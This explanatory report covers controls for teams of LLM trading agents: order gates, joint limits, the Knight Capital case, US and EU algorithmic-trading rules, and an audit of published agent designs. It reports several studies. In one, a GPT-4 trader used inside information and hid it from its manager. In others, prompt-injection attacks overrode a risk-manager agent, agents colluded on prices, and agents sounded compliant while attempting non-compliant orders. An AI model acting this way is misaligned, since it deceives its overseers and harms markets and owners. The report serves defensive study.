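# Keeping teams of AI trading agents within safety limits

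## AI trading teams and where limits can be placed on them

An AI trading team is a group of AI agents with different roles, such as analyst, portfolio manager, risk manager and trader, that together decide on trades for one owner. Each agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model, trained on text, that also runs chatbots. The program supplies the model with prices and news and carries out its requests, such as fetching a company's accounts or sending an order to a broker. Banks and funds have long used limits, such as a cap on order size or a rule that stops trading after a loss, to keep human traders and older trading software from breaking the law or risking more than the owner intends. A limit's effect depends on where it is applied between the model's reading of the news and the trade itself, and on whose orders count toward it.

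### One trade through TradingAgents

*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) copies the organization of a trading firm and includes the log of one decision, on whether to buy Apple shares on 19 November 2024.

Four analyst agents start at the same time, covering price patterns, news, social media and company accounts. Each writes a report into a shared record that later agents consult. Xiao and colleagues prefer written reports to open conversation because details get lost as a conversation lengthens. In the Apple case, the technical analyst reported that the share price rose from $220.75 to $228.02 over two weeks. The social media analyst found no Reddit posts and used a sentiment score instead. The fundamentals analyst noted a share price of about 38 times earnings and heavy selling by insiders, and suggested considering short-term bets against the stock.

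Two researcher agents then debate, one arguing for the purchase and the other against it. A facilitator agent picks the prevailing side, and a trader agent turns the result into a proposal. Three risk agents debate that proposal. For Apple, the aggressive agent saw momentum, the conservative agent wanted to wait for a better price, and the neutral agent suggested buying gradually with stop-loss orders, which sell a position once the price falls to a set level. A fund manager agent read all this and answered "Buy".

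The answer did not specify a number of shares, a price or a maximum loss. It called stop-loss orders prudent, but the published log contains none. The risk team in this design gives advice in prose, and the fund manager, another language model, can accept or ignore it.

The log also shows how an error can spread from one agent to others. The technical analyst reported that Apple's relative strength index, which compares recent rises with recent falls on a scale from 0 to 100, had reached 100 on 5 November. The data apparently began on 4 November, so the index was based on one daily change, and a single rise of any size gives 100. The aggressive risk agent took the reading as a sign of strength and the conservative one took it as a warning, but neither asked how many days of prices it was based on.

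Xiao and colleagues tested the team on historical prices from January to March 2024. It gained at least 23% on each of three stocks, with a maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a high point to a later low) between 0.91% and 2.11%. Xiao and colleagues credit the risk agents' debates for the small drawdowns, but the evidence for this is thin. A simple rule that bets on prices returning to their average, with no risk team, had a drawdown of 0.86% on Apple, compared with the team's 0.91%. They report no test of the same team without its risk agents, and they say the period contained few setbacks.

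### From "Buy" to an order

When an agent outputs "Buy", code has to turn that into an order with a side, a quantity and usually a price before an exchange can execute it. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, treats confusing a desired portfolio with an executable order as a critical design failure, because it hides delays, costs and unfilled orders.

Most stock exchanges keep a limit order book for each share, which lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell. The best bid is the highest price any buyer offers, the best ask is the lowest price any seller asks, and the spread is the gap between them. Depth is the number of shares on offer at each price. A limit order specifies the worst price the sender will accept and stays in the book if nobody meets that price. A market order specifies no price and is filled immediately at whatever prices are available.

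Suppose the best bid is $99.98, and sellers offer 200 shares at $100.00, 300 at $100.05 and 500 at $100.20. A market order for 600 shares takes the first two offers and 100 shares of the third. The buyer pays $60,035, about $100.06 a share, and the best ask is now $100.20. An order's effect on the price is called price impact. A limit order for 600 shares at $100.05 would have bought 500, and the other 100 would have stayed in the book as the new best bid. Impact grows as depth shrinks, so an order size that is harmless in a calm market can move the price sharply in a panic.

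Agents can also sell short, which means they borrow shares, sell them, and must buy them back later. Someone who buys $10,000 of shares can lose at most $10,000, but someone who sells $10,000 short loses $20,000 if the price triples, and the possible loss has no upper limit. TradingAgents took short positions in its test, and a limit that counts only purchases would not have covered them.

### Where a limit can sit

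The order path is the series of steps an order passes through between an agent's decision and the exchange. An order gate is code on that path that checks orders and can reject them before they reach the market. Limits can also be placed before the order path begins or outside the owner's systems.

| Place | Example | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | A sentence that forbids holding more than 10% in one company | One agent, as far as the model complies |
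| Messages between agents | A risk manager agent must approve each proposal | Proposals that go through that agent |
| Code in the order path | An order gate rejects any order above 1,000 shares | Every order on that path |
| The account | No borrowing and no short selling | Every order from the account, whichever agent sent it |
| The broker | A check on credit and order size | The client's accounts with that broker |
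| The exchange | A circuit breaker, an automatic pause after a large price move | Everyone who trades there |
| The law | A ban on market manipulation | Everyone under that law, mostly after the fact |

Instructions are the easiest of these to add and the least dependable. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that put GPT-4 in the role of a trader under pressure and gave it inside information. In most runs, the model traded on that information, and it usually concealed this from its manager. The strongest instruction against illegal trading brought the rate close to zero but did not eliminate it. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may comply more often. Still, an instruction only makes a prohibited order less likely and does not block it if the model produces one.

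A second experiment in the same survey tested the same kind of rule in different places. Researchers tried 36 attacks meant to make an agent take an unauthorized action. An agent with direct access accepted all 36, and an agent with the rules in its instructions accepted 20. In another design, the agent could only submit a structured proposal, and separate code checked identity, mandate and approvals before issuing a one-time permit for that exact trade. This design accepted none of the attacks and passed all eight valid requests. The designers present the figures only as a demonstration of the mechanism, and eight valid requests are too few to reliably estimate how often these checks would obstruct ordinary business.

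Moving the rule into a conversation between agents does not solve the problem. Ren and colleagues report that when attackers used crafted text to override a risk manager agent's instructions, its decision flipped on 95.5% to 98.9% of the days on which an attack was possible. Majority voting also failed once compromised agents held the majority.

Xia and colleagues therefore want position limits outside the model, along with a kill switch that cancels all open orders and immediately stops the system. Position limits cap how much of an asset, a sector or the whole market an account may hold. They found that trading-agent studies often mention such mechanisms in passing but rarely specify them well enough to reproduce. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examines fifteen published designs for robustness and security failures.

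A limit enforced in code can still fail if the code reads wrong data. If the team's ledger shows 2% of capital in a company when the account really holds 9%, a gate with a 10% limit will let through another 8%, bringing the real holding to 17%. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which small changes to agents' portfolio records grew into extreme concentration and large drawdowns without tripping any risk control. A gate should take its positions from the broker's records, since the agents' own memory may be wrong.

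Limits at the account, the broker or the exchange hold even when all of the owner's code fails, which is one attraction of arrangements such as Robinhood's separate accounts for AI agents. But these limits are less precise, because an exchange, for example, cannot tell that an owner wanted only a quarter of the money in chip makers.

### Blocking an act and punishing it

A correct order gate prevents any forbidden order from being sent. A surveillance rule checks orders after they are sent and raises an alert when they match a given pattern, and legal penalties come even later.

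Which of these an owner can use depends on whether a single order reveals the forbidden act. An order for 5,000 shares clearly breaks a 1,000-share limit. But a purchase based on an insider tip produces the same order as one based on a public report, so a gate that checks only orders can't distinguish them. Manipulation often involves a sequence of orders that may each look normal, such as large orders that a trader places and then cancels to mislead others. For acts like these, the owner must rely largely on detection.

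An agent's own account is poor evidence for detecting violations. Ren and colleagues describe a test called ReguSim that separately records what an agent says, what order it attempts, whether controls block the order, and what is visible to a surveillance monitor. Agents that cited the rules and sounded compliant still attempted non-compliant orders. Punishment falls on the firm, and the European markets regulator, ESMA, holds a firm fully responsible even for algorithms it gets from others. A fine may persuade the firm to build better controls, but it doesn't affect the model's next order unless the firm acts on it.

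Blocking also has drawbacks. A gate that stops all orders after a sharp fall also stops any sale that would have reduced the owner's risk.

### Four agents at 10% each

"Joint behaviour" can mean that the agents in one team together build a position nobody chose. It can also mean that many separate teams react alike in one market, or that rivals collude, with or without an agreement, to earn more than competition would allow. The controls differ because a single team has one owner who can see and stop every order.

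The owner of a team of four agents might want at most 25% of the capital in chip makers and give each agent a limit of 10% of the team's capital in that sector. If all four read the same favourable report and buy up to their limits, the team holds 40% in chip makers, although each agent has stayed within its limit. If the sector then falls by 30%, the team loses 12% of its capital, more than the 7.5% the owner had accepted. A further check that caps any single company at 10% of the account would not prevent this if each agent chose a different chip maker.

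With *x*₁ to *x*₄ as the agents' holdings in the sector, the individual limits say that each *x* is at most 10%, which bounds the sum only at 40%. The owner needs a joint limit, a limit on the sum itself:

*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ ≤ 25%

Limiting each agent to 6.25% would guarantee that the team stays within 25%, but an agent with good reason to hold more could not use capacity the others leave unused. A shared counter in the order gate solves this but creates a timing problem. Say the team holds 21% and two agents each send an order for 4% at the same moment. If the gate checks both orders before it records either, both pass and the total reaches 29%. The gate has to handle orders one at a time and count those still waiting in the book as if they had already traded. Even then, rising prices can push the total past 25% without a new order, which only monitoring will catch.

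Agents can also work against each other. If one agent buys 100 shares at $100.00 in the order book above while another sells 100 short at $99.98, the team loses $2 plus two sets of fees and holds no net position. If their orders trade with each other, that is a self-match, a trade in which the same owner is both buyer and seller. Exchanges watch for self-matches because people use them to fake activity, but two agents can cause one without either intending or noticing it.

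Opposite positions also complicate the joint limit. Suppose one agent holds 10% in one chip maker and another is short 10% in a second. The team's net position is zero, but it loses on both if the first company's shares fall and the second's rise. The owner therefore needs to cap both the net position and the gross position, which is 20% in this example. If the second agent closes its short position, the order looks cautious on its own but raises the team's net position from zero to 10%.

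None of this accounting covers teams with different owners. A thousand teams could each stay within 25% and all sell on the same afternoon. The evidence on whether they would is mixed. Ren and colleagues cite simulations in which similar instructions produced correlated trading, but also Federal Reserve experiments in which LLM agents herded less than people did. Agents can also collude without holding a large position. In another experiment that Ren and colleagues review, GPT-4 agents that set prices for competing sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level without any instruction to cooperate. No single firm can tell from its own records whether correlated trading or collusion is happening in a live market.

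### How far such teams are in use

Companies use agents in finance, but mostly not for the whole process from analysis to trading on an exchange. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reported in July that major US banks were giving agents jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management. *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents* (Mannix, 2026) described agents as helping human managers by analysing investments, risks and portfolio choices on a large scale. In September, *Agents are invading. Will it stick?* (Graham, 2026) found that agentic features were becoming common in the workflow tools of capital markets.

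AI trading teams are hard to count. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise scepticism about banks' claims because the industry has no clear definition of adoption and no good way to measure the return. Wong (2026), in *Who's counting the agent army?*, argues that agents are multiplying faster than the controls to manage them. Agents do trade real money on their own in public contests. Ren and colleagues report that in one contest, Alpha Arena, six leading models traded cryptocurrency contracts and most lost money over a short season.

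Many practitioners doubt that autonomous traders will arrive soon. In November 2026, traders said that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them employed for a while (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). They have an obvious interest in that answer, but Matthew Cheung, who runs the technology firm ipushpull, also expected no fully autonomous agents in financial markets for quite a long time (The TRADE, *Automation cannot replace human traders, experts stress*). Senior bond traders at a Boston summit welcomed automation but held that duties to clients must govern its use (Barnes, 2026, *Buy-side traders say AI’s promise is tempered by fiduciary responsibility*). Eden Simmer, who heads global equity trading at the asset manager Pimco, told a panel that in very volatile markets "you shut the machine off and you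 go to the human" (The TRADE, *Human traders remain relevant in an AI-driven world, experts say*).

Some firms that employ traders are considering whether to replace ten traders with eight AI agents, one AI engineer and one risk manager. *AI could shrink trader roles*, which draws on markets heads at DekaBank and BNP Paribas Asset Management, describes this as a question for the near future.

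## Knight Capital's 2012 loss and the rules for automated trading

AI trading teams are subject to rules that regulators wrote for ordinary trading software, which follows fixed instructions and contains no language model. The rules are meant to prevent events like Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. Knight was a US broker whose trades, for itself and its customers, made up about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the day's events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm.

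### Forty-five minutes of unwanted orders

Knight sent orders to the market through a program called SMARS, which split a customer's order, the parent order, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a new programme for retail investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The new code was to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Knight also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker that had once started Power Peg and would now start the new code.

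Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. After that, if anything started the old function, it would keep sending child orders no matter how many shares had already traded.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July 2012, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

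Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached SMARS. Staff looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made things worse by starting Power Peg on those servers too.

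Within about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks and short about $3.15 billion in the other 74. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so the error also changed the prices other investors got.

Knight had limits, but several of them could not stop an order. The account where the stray trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but the software that sent orders did not check it. The firm's main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades had happened, and it fell behind when volume was heavy. It did not show the limits or raise alarms, so whoever watched it had to know each limit already. Senior staff saw the position growing at the opening but could not quickly tell where it came from. Knight also kept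 the price of each order within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but this control did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, as the 212 had.

Most of the checks that could reject an erroneous order ran before orders reached SMARS, but the error began inside SMARS. Comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it could have caught the error. A cap on the size of individual orders probably would not have, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. Knight also lacked a firm-wide capital limit that blocked orders automatically, and its technicians had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

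Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had lost, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which Knight had been required to follow for about a year before the accident. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks quoted prices from leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, but the firm changed only the system involved.

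### The US rule puts the checks with the broker

The market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange. It also covers brokers that let customers send orders to the exchange through them, according to the SEC release that introduced it, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010).

Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker must set credit or capital thresholds in advance, for each customer and for itself as a whole, and reject any order that would exceed them. If a customer has a threshold of $5 million and has used $4.8 million, the broker must reject an order for $300,000, even though the order is small. Where appropriate, the broker must also set thresholds by sector or by security.

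The broker must also reject likely mistakes, such as orders with a price or size out of range and orders that seem to duplicate others. The rule allows for price and size limits on single orders and on orders over a short period. At Knight, only a running total of orders would have looked wrong. The broker must also block orders for securities that a customer is not allowed to trade, and limit access to people and accounts it has approved.

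All these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund's own order gate cannot replace the broker's. As a narrow exception, the broker may assign specific legal compliance checks by written contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker and has better access to the end customer. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* reports that SEC staff ruled this out when the customer trades for its own account. The broker must always keep control of the financial thresholds.

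At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and the SEC counted that wording as a further violation.

The thresholds exist to limit the broker's own exposure, so they may be looser than the owner's own limit for a sector.

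### The EU rule covers the whole life of an algorithm

In the EU, the trading firm itself carries most of the duties. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets out these duties. It fills in the details of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms.

A firm must test a trading algorithm in an environment separate from the live system before using it. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, that it keeps working in stressed markets and that the firm can switch it off when necessary. Someone designated by senior management then authorizes its use. The firm must also set limits in advance on the algorithm's positions and orders, the number of securities it may trade and the number of trading venues it may use. An algorithm that only picks investments for people to trade by hand is exempt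 from the tests.

Once the algorithm is live, the firm must apply these controls to its orders before they reach a venue:

- Price collars block orders whose price is outside a set range.
- Caps on value and volume block unusually large orders.
- Message limits stop the algorithm from flooding the order book with new, changed or cancelled orders.
- An execution throttle disables the system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it on again.

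A sensible throttle would have stopped Power Peg early. RTS 6 also requires firms to count orders against their limits as soon as they send them, which helps prevent two agents from each using the same remaining capacity.

The kill switch in RTS 6 lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, at any or all venues. To use it selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, so it could not have undone Knight's 4 million trades. A separate article requires the firm to be able to shut down the algorithm without disrupting the market.

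The trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor the algorithm in real time while it trades, with alerts within five seconds of an event. To guard against errors in its own ledger, the firm must reconcile its logs with the records of its brokers and venues, and do so in real time if they supply the data in real time. Once a year the risk function writes a validation report on the algorithms and their controls, and senior management approves it. The firm must also run a stress test at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

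A broker that gives clients direct electronic access must run its own controls on their orders, separate from the clients' controls, and only the broker may change the settings. The EU and US rules are similar on this point.

A 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets led the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to examine firms' use of such controls. It found in 2024 that most firms had them, but that their practice varied and was not always robust. In February 2026 it published non-binding guidance, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. ESMA expects firms to have hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and recommends soft blocks, which warn a trader who is approaching a limit. It also expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, to prevent loops like the one behind Knight's failure.

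### What regulators have told firms about AI

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, but ESMA recommends that supervisors look at how firms cover it in their annual self-assessments. ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. This is hard to do with a language model, because its explanation of a decision may not describe what actually produced the decision.

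ESMA's most useful advice for AI trading teams is to set pre-trade controls with "the full range" of possible trading signals in mind, including signals from technology that does not always give the same output for the same input. The advice is for firms in which generative AI produces a signal and ordinary software turns it into orders, often with no human involved. A firm that sized its limits by what the model did in a calm test period would not be following this advice.

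The EU's AI Act adds little for now. ESMA notes that the act does not class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, though the list of high-risk uses comes up for review every year. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* recommends that firms in Britain consider ESMA's briefing by analogy, because the British regulator reviewed algorithmic trading controls at several firms in August 2025.

In the United States, guidance comes mainly from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees brokers. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) treats its existing rules as applying to generative AI as they do to any other technology. The report warns that agents may act beyond the authority the user intended, and that long chains of reasoning are hard to audit. It advises firms, but does not require them, to keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which model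 version they used and when, and consider guardrails that restrict what agents can do. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by Ruppert, the FINRA executive who co-leads its work on the subject, lists trade execution agents among the types that brokers were beginning to explore, and notes that the post creates no new requirements.

Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reported on 7 December that FINRA now wants brokers to tighten their controls on AI going into 2027. Such controls are often missing, at least at banks. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or protocols for reporting their failures.

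### Who answers for an AI trading team

RTS 6 applies even if a person approves each order, because ESMA counts trading as algorithmic when a computer determines any parameter of the order, such as its timing or quantity. Trading is not algorithmic if the agents only point out an opportunity and a person decides on the order and places it by hand. Many banks that use agents as research aids presumably trade this way.

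A firm that trades is responsible even for algorithms it gets from others, so ESMA wants its contracts to let it suspend trading without the supplier's consent. If one company's algorithm generates the orders and another firm executes them, the executing firm is responsible for compliance with RTS 6. If both are investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading, both are responsible. This implies that a company that only supplies the language model has no duties under RTS 6. A private owner of a trading agent is not an investment firm either, so the duties fall on the broker. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats in the US House of Representatives have asked the SEC about broker-dealers' responsibilities for such agents.

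It is also a safe inference that an AI risk manager cannot take over the roles RTS 6 gives to people. The risk function must verify any exception for a blocked order before a designated individual authorizes it, and a member of staff must restart a system that the throttle has disabled. The risk function must also be independent of the trader and able to challenge them. The risk agents in TradingAgents would not meet that requirement, because the fund manager agent could ignore their advice. Soft blocks also lose much of their value if the "trader" who confirms the order is another language model.

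### Whether a new prompt needs a new test

RTS 6 requires firms to test an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. ESMA defines a substantial update as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Examples from ESMA include changing decision rules, adding a new outside provider or data feed, and retraining or modifying a machine-learning component. Replacing one language model with another closely matches these examples.

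A changed prompt should count whenever it may change what the agents trade, even though prompts are not among the examples. An instruction such as "sell if the price falls by 5%" is a decision rule wherever the firm writes it down. This is an inference from ESMA's definition, but a firm would probably find it hard to argue the opposite.

Changes from outside the firm are harder to manage. A provider may update a model without changing its name, so the firm may not know there is anything to test. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change, and it expects firms to manage that risk. For a language model, this probably means using a fixed version or repeating the tests on a schedule.

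The guidance leaves unclear when a firm should retest agents that have a memory. Ordinary software keeps its rules in code and receives market data separately, but a language model gets both as text. If an agent notes after a bad trade that it should avoid chip makers before they report results, the note works like a new rule. A firm that retested the team after every such note could hardly trade. One workable reading is that the firm should test the team with its memory in use and retest when the way it stores or uses notes changes, but no regulator has endorsed this.

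The US rule does not prescribe tests for each change, but the SEC treated Knight's careless installation of code as a breach of the general duty to maintain reasonably designed controls. A careless change of prompt at a broker could breach the same duty. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page also notes that people at brokers must register if they design or significantly modify algorithmic trading strategies. It is unsettled whether rewriting a prompt counts as a significant modification.

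### Whether limits apply to each agent or to the firm

The US rule applies thresholds to each customer's combined orders. If four agents trade for one owner through one broker, their orders should therefore count together. This is a straightforward inference, since the agents are not customers. An owner with accounts at two brokers has a separate threshold at each, and neither broker sees the owner's combined orders.

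RTS 6 requires limits on each strategy's positions, and controls on clients, securities, traders, desks or the whole firm "where appropriate". That list does not include agents. ESMA defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective through one or more algorithms and results in observable trading. The twelve agents in TradingAgents would form a single strategy under that definition, because together they produce one decision. Four agents that each trade on their own could be one strategy or four, and ESMA warns firms against defining strategies too broadly or too narrowly.

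A firm that treats the four agents as separate strategies could set a limit for each and none for the four combined. RTS 6 still requires the firm to block orders that risk compromising its own risk thresholds. If the firm has adopted 25% as a threshold for the whole team, it must enforce that threshold, but RTS 6 does not require it to choose that figure or to set any limit for that sector.

ESMA also says that traders should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting an order into smaller ones. An agent could do this without intending to evade the limit, for example by trying two orders of 750 shares after the gate rejects one for 1,500. The gate therefore has to add up recent orders as well as check each one. Neither rule adds up the positions of different owners, so when many teams sell at once, the remaining protection is a measure such as an exchange's trading pause.

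## Controls missing from fifteen published trading-agent designs

US and EU rules require checks that automatically reject a bad order, however convincing the reasons for it sound. Most academic designs for AI trading agents lack such checks. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Mengxiao Wang and Nitesh Saxena of Texas A&M University rated fifteen designs, including TradingAgents, on how well they would cope with a market shock or an attacker. They then examined the code of the seven with an official release.

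The FARSIGHT rating scheme has nine criteria. Each has a yes-or-no checklist of features that a paper might describe, and a fixed rule converts the answers into full, partial or no credit. For full credit on limiting losses, a paper must state a numerical limit and describe code that enforces it without input from a model or a person. A design that merely becomes more cautious after a loss gets partial credit. The table shows how many designs received each level of credit.

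| Criterion | No credit | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of a crash | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Fast reaction to a shock | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Limiting losses | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Recovery after a crash | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Checking news and other sources | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Resisting planted instructions | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Restricting tools | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Protecting memory | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Containing a compromised agent | 6 | 7 | 2 |

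Two raters working separately agreed on 126 of the 135 ratings, so the scores are fairly reproducible. But the scores measure only what a paper mentions, and a paper about investment returns may leave out a control that its authors thought too routine to describe.

The designs are less secure than their security scores suggest. All nine full marks went to designs that lack the component an attacker would target, such as a long-term memory. Partial credit is also easy to earn. For example, a debate between agents counts as a defence against prompt injection, which is text planted in what an agent reads so that the agent takes it as an instruction.

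### Four minutes to react

None of the fifteen papers describes a way to halt trading without a model call. Such a halt needs little code. A program monitors the broker's prices and, after a sharp move, makes the order gate reject new orders for a set time. In the two researchers' simulated market, this order freeze, combined with loss limits, kept AI agents from causing or deepening crashes.

In TradingAgents, the risk agents can object to a trade only after reading the reports and debating. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports a median of more than 240 seconds per decision over five runs in the fastest configuration, so most users would wait longer. The paper estimates that about ten seconds is enough for daily trading. A four-minute wait may not matter to someone who trades once a day in a calm market, but Knight Capital's faulty software averaged about 350,000 trades every four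 minutes.

A better model would not change these ratings, because they concern controls outside the model. TradingAgents now uses GPT-6 Sol by default and still has no such halt. Newer models are also still vulnerable to prompt injection. In one set of tests, planted instructions succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What the released code contains

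The researchers audited the code without running it. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 read each release three times with the same checklists and cite the lines behind each judgement. A script separately searched for telltale code, such as calls to a broker.

The ratings for papers and code matched in 39 of 63 comparisons. The code scored higher in 21 and lower in three. Ten of the 21 higher scores occurred because none of the released code can send orders. An agent that cannot trade cannot misuse a brokerage account, so it scores well on restricting tools and containing a compromised agent.

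The audit's main finding is that no release enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. A release with no order path only prints recommendations, so it has no orders to limit. The gap becomes dangerous once someone connects the program to a brokerage account and assumes that it includes the risk controls described in the paper. Many people could do this, since TradingAgents had more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by October 2026.

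Some of those controls do not exist in the code. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the release has neither, which accounts for all three of the worse ratings. ContestTrade is named after a contest between its agents, but the released program never runs it. FinMem's risk-averse mode is inactive. TradingAgents has a stop-loss field, but the model fills it in as part of its report and no code acts on it. Knight lost its money through old code that it thought was inactive, and users of these releases could make the opposite mistake by relying on protection that never runs.

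The exact number of agreements is less reliable than these specific gaps. Claude saw the paper ratings before it judged the code, which may have biased its answers towards them, and agreement falls to 31 of 63 if half-present features count as absent. In a separate trial on five of the papers, ratings from ChatGPT's research tool differed from the human ratings in 24 of 45 cases. The absence of broker calls and enforced limits is easier to confirm. The script found no broker call in any release, and a second check against the source code confirmed the claims the paper relies on.

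For each of the fifteen designs, the researchers sent their assessment to the first author. StockAgent's first author replied that the team had not considered these issues and would improve the system.

### Agents that can already place orders

*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a later study, examines 26 products that do reach the market. They trade options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell shares at a set price by a set date. Only ten of the 22 systems that can place orders enforce a limit outside the model before an order goes out, though that is better than the academic releases. Seventeen of the 26 can trade without any mandatory human step, and none authenticates the text it reads or compares its market data with a second source. These counts are based on public code and documents, so a broker may have controls that it does not publish.

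A limit on order size is too weak for options. In Wang and Saxena's example, an investor who sells one option and buys another as protection can lose at most $400. Without the protective option, the possible loss is $9,900 on the same number of contracts. The order gate therefore has to calculate the largest possible loss of the whole position, which only four of the 22 systems do.

An approval step also adds little protection if the agent approves its own orders. The broker tastytrade requires a trial run before an agent's order, but the same agent requests the trial and uses the resulting permit, so the step confirms only that the order matches the trial request.

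### What a team's sandbox has to contain

A sandbox is an environment where a program can run without access to the rest of the owner's systems. The weaknesses in the released code suggest that a trading team's sandbox needs four things.

The sandbox must isolate any code that the model writes. ContestTrade and FinRobot run such code directly on the machine that runs the trading program, where it may be able to read passwords and change records. An agent can have good reasons to write code, such as comparing a thousand past prices. The sandbox should give that code the prices and accept a result, but deny it access to the network, the team's files and the broker connection. A cap on running time stops a program that never finishes. Even with these controls, the code can produce a wrong result that leads to a bad trade.

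The model should not have access to credentials, the passwords and keys for accounts and data services, because any text it receives can end up in its answers, in a log or in another agent's input. A separate program can hold the keys, take a request for Apple's annual report, for example, and return only the report. That program also has to remove keys from error messages. When a company filing fails to download in FinRobot, the model receives an error message that includes the access key.

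Each agent should have only the access it needs, as *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* recommends. Analyst agents can read data but not trade. If only the order gate holds the key needed to place orders, an agent that finds another route to the broker still cannot trade.

Four of the seven releases save notes or documents in memory and reuse them later without checking them, so one false report can affect decisions for weeks. The recommended remedy is to quarantine each new observation until the system has checked its source and compared it with market data. Each entry should also record who wrote it and when, so that the owner can remove a false one and find the trades that relied on it.

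Such a check could also make it easier to decide when to retest a team that learns. A note that amounts to a new trading rule could require a person's approval before it is saved, while a record of yesterday's prices would not. The team would adapt more slowly as a result.

Finally, agents should not automatically trust each other. StockAgent simulates a market and adds each agent's forum posts, unfiltered, to every other agent's prompts the next day. A safer design would check what other agents claim. If another agent tells the trader that the risk manager has approved 5,000 shares, the trader's program should look for that approval in a record that only the risk manager can write to. An analyst without permission to trade should not be able to gain it by asking an agent that has it.

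Owners can test these barriers before they risk money. *FinVault* (2026) provides a test environment in which financial agents read and change working databases. The environment enforces permissions and compliance rules and logs every action. Many earlier tests gave agents scripted replies instead of working tools, so those tests cannot show whether a permission check works.

### Checks on messages between agents

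When one organization controls all the agents in a team, it can impose checks on every message between them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement singular governance in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. That control ends when the agents deal with other firms' agents.

The simplest check is of a message's format. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which every message has fixed fields for its sender, recipient, type, content and time, and the system delivers only messages of a known type. The system also logs everything, so the owner can replay a decision later. The format check stops garbled messages, but a false report in the right format still gets through.

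Code can also check the numbers in a message. In *BiasMix-Finance*, code compares the portfolio that a language model proposes with numerical caps and, if the portfolio breaks one, replaces it with the nearest portfolio that satisfies them all. Suppose the model proposes 50%, 30% and 20% in three funds, and the cap is 40% for each. If "nearest" means the smallest sum of squared changes, the corrected portfolio is 40%, 35% and 25%. The same proposal always gets the same correction, which makes the rule easy to audit. However, the owner ends up with a portfolio that no agent proposed, so for a large breach it may be wiser to reject the proposal and alert someone.

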